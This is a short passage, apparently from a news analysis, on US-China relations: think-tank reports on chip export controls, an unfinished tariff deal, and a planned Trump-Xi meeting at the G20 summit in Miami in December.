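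Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could still strain relations. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said Washington could either bargain with China over its technology controls or enforce them strictly, but considered a middle path more likely. Any offer to trade chips for pacing would depend on that choice. Trump and Xi still had tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle, and were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
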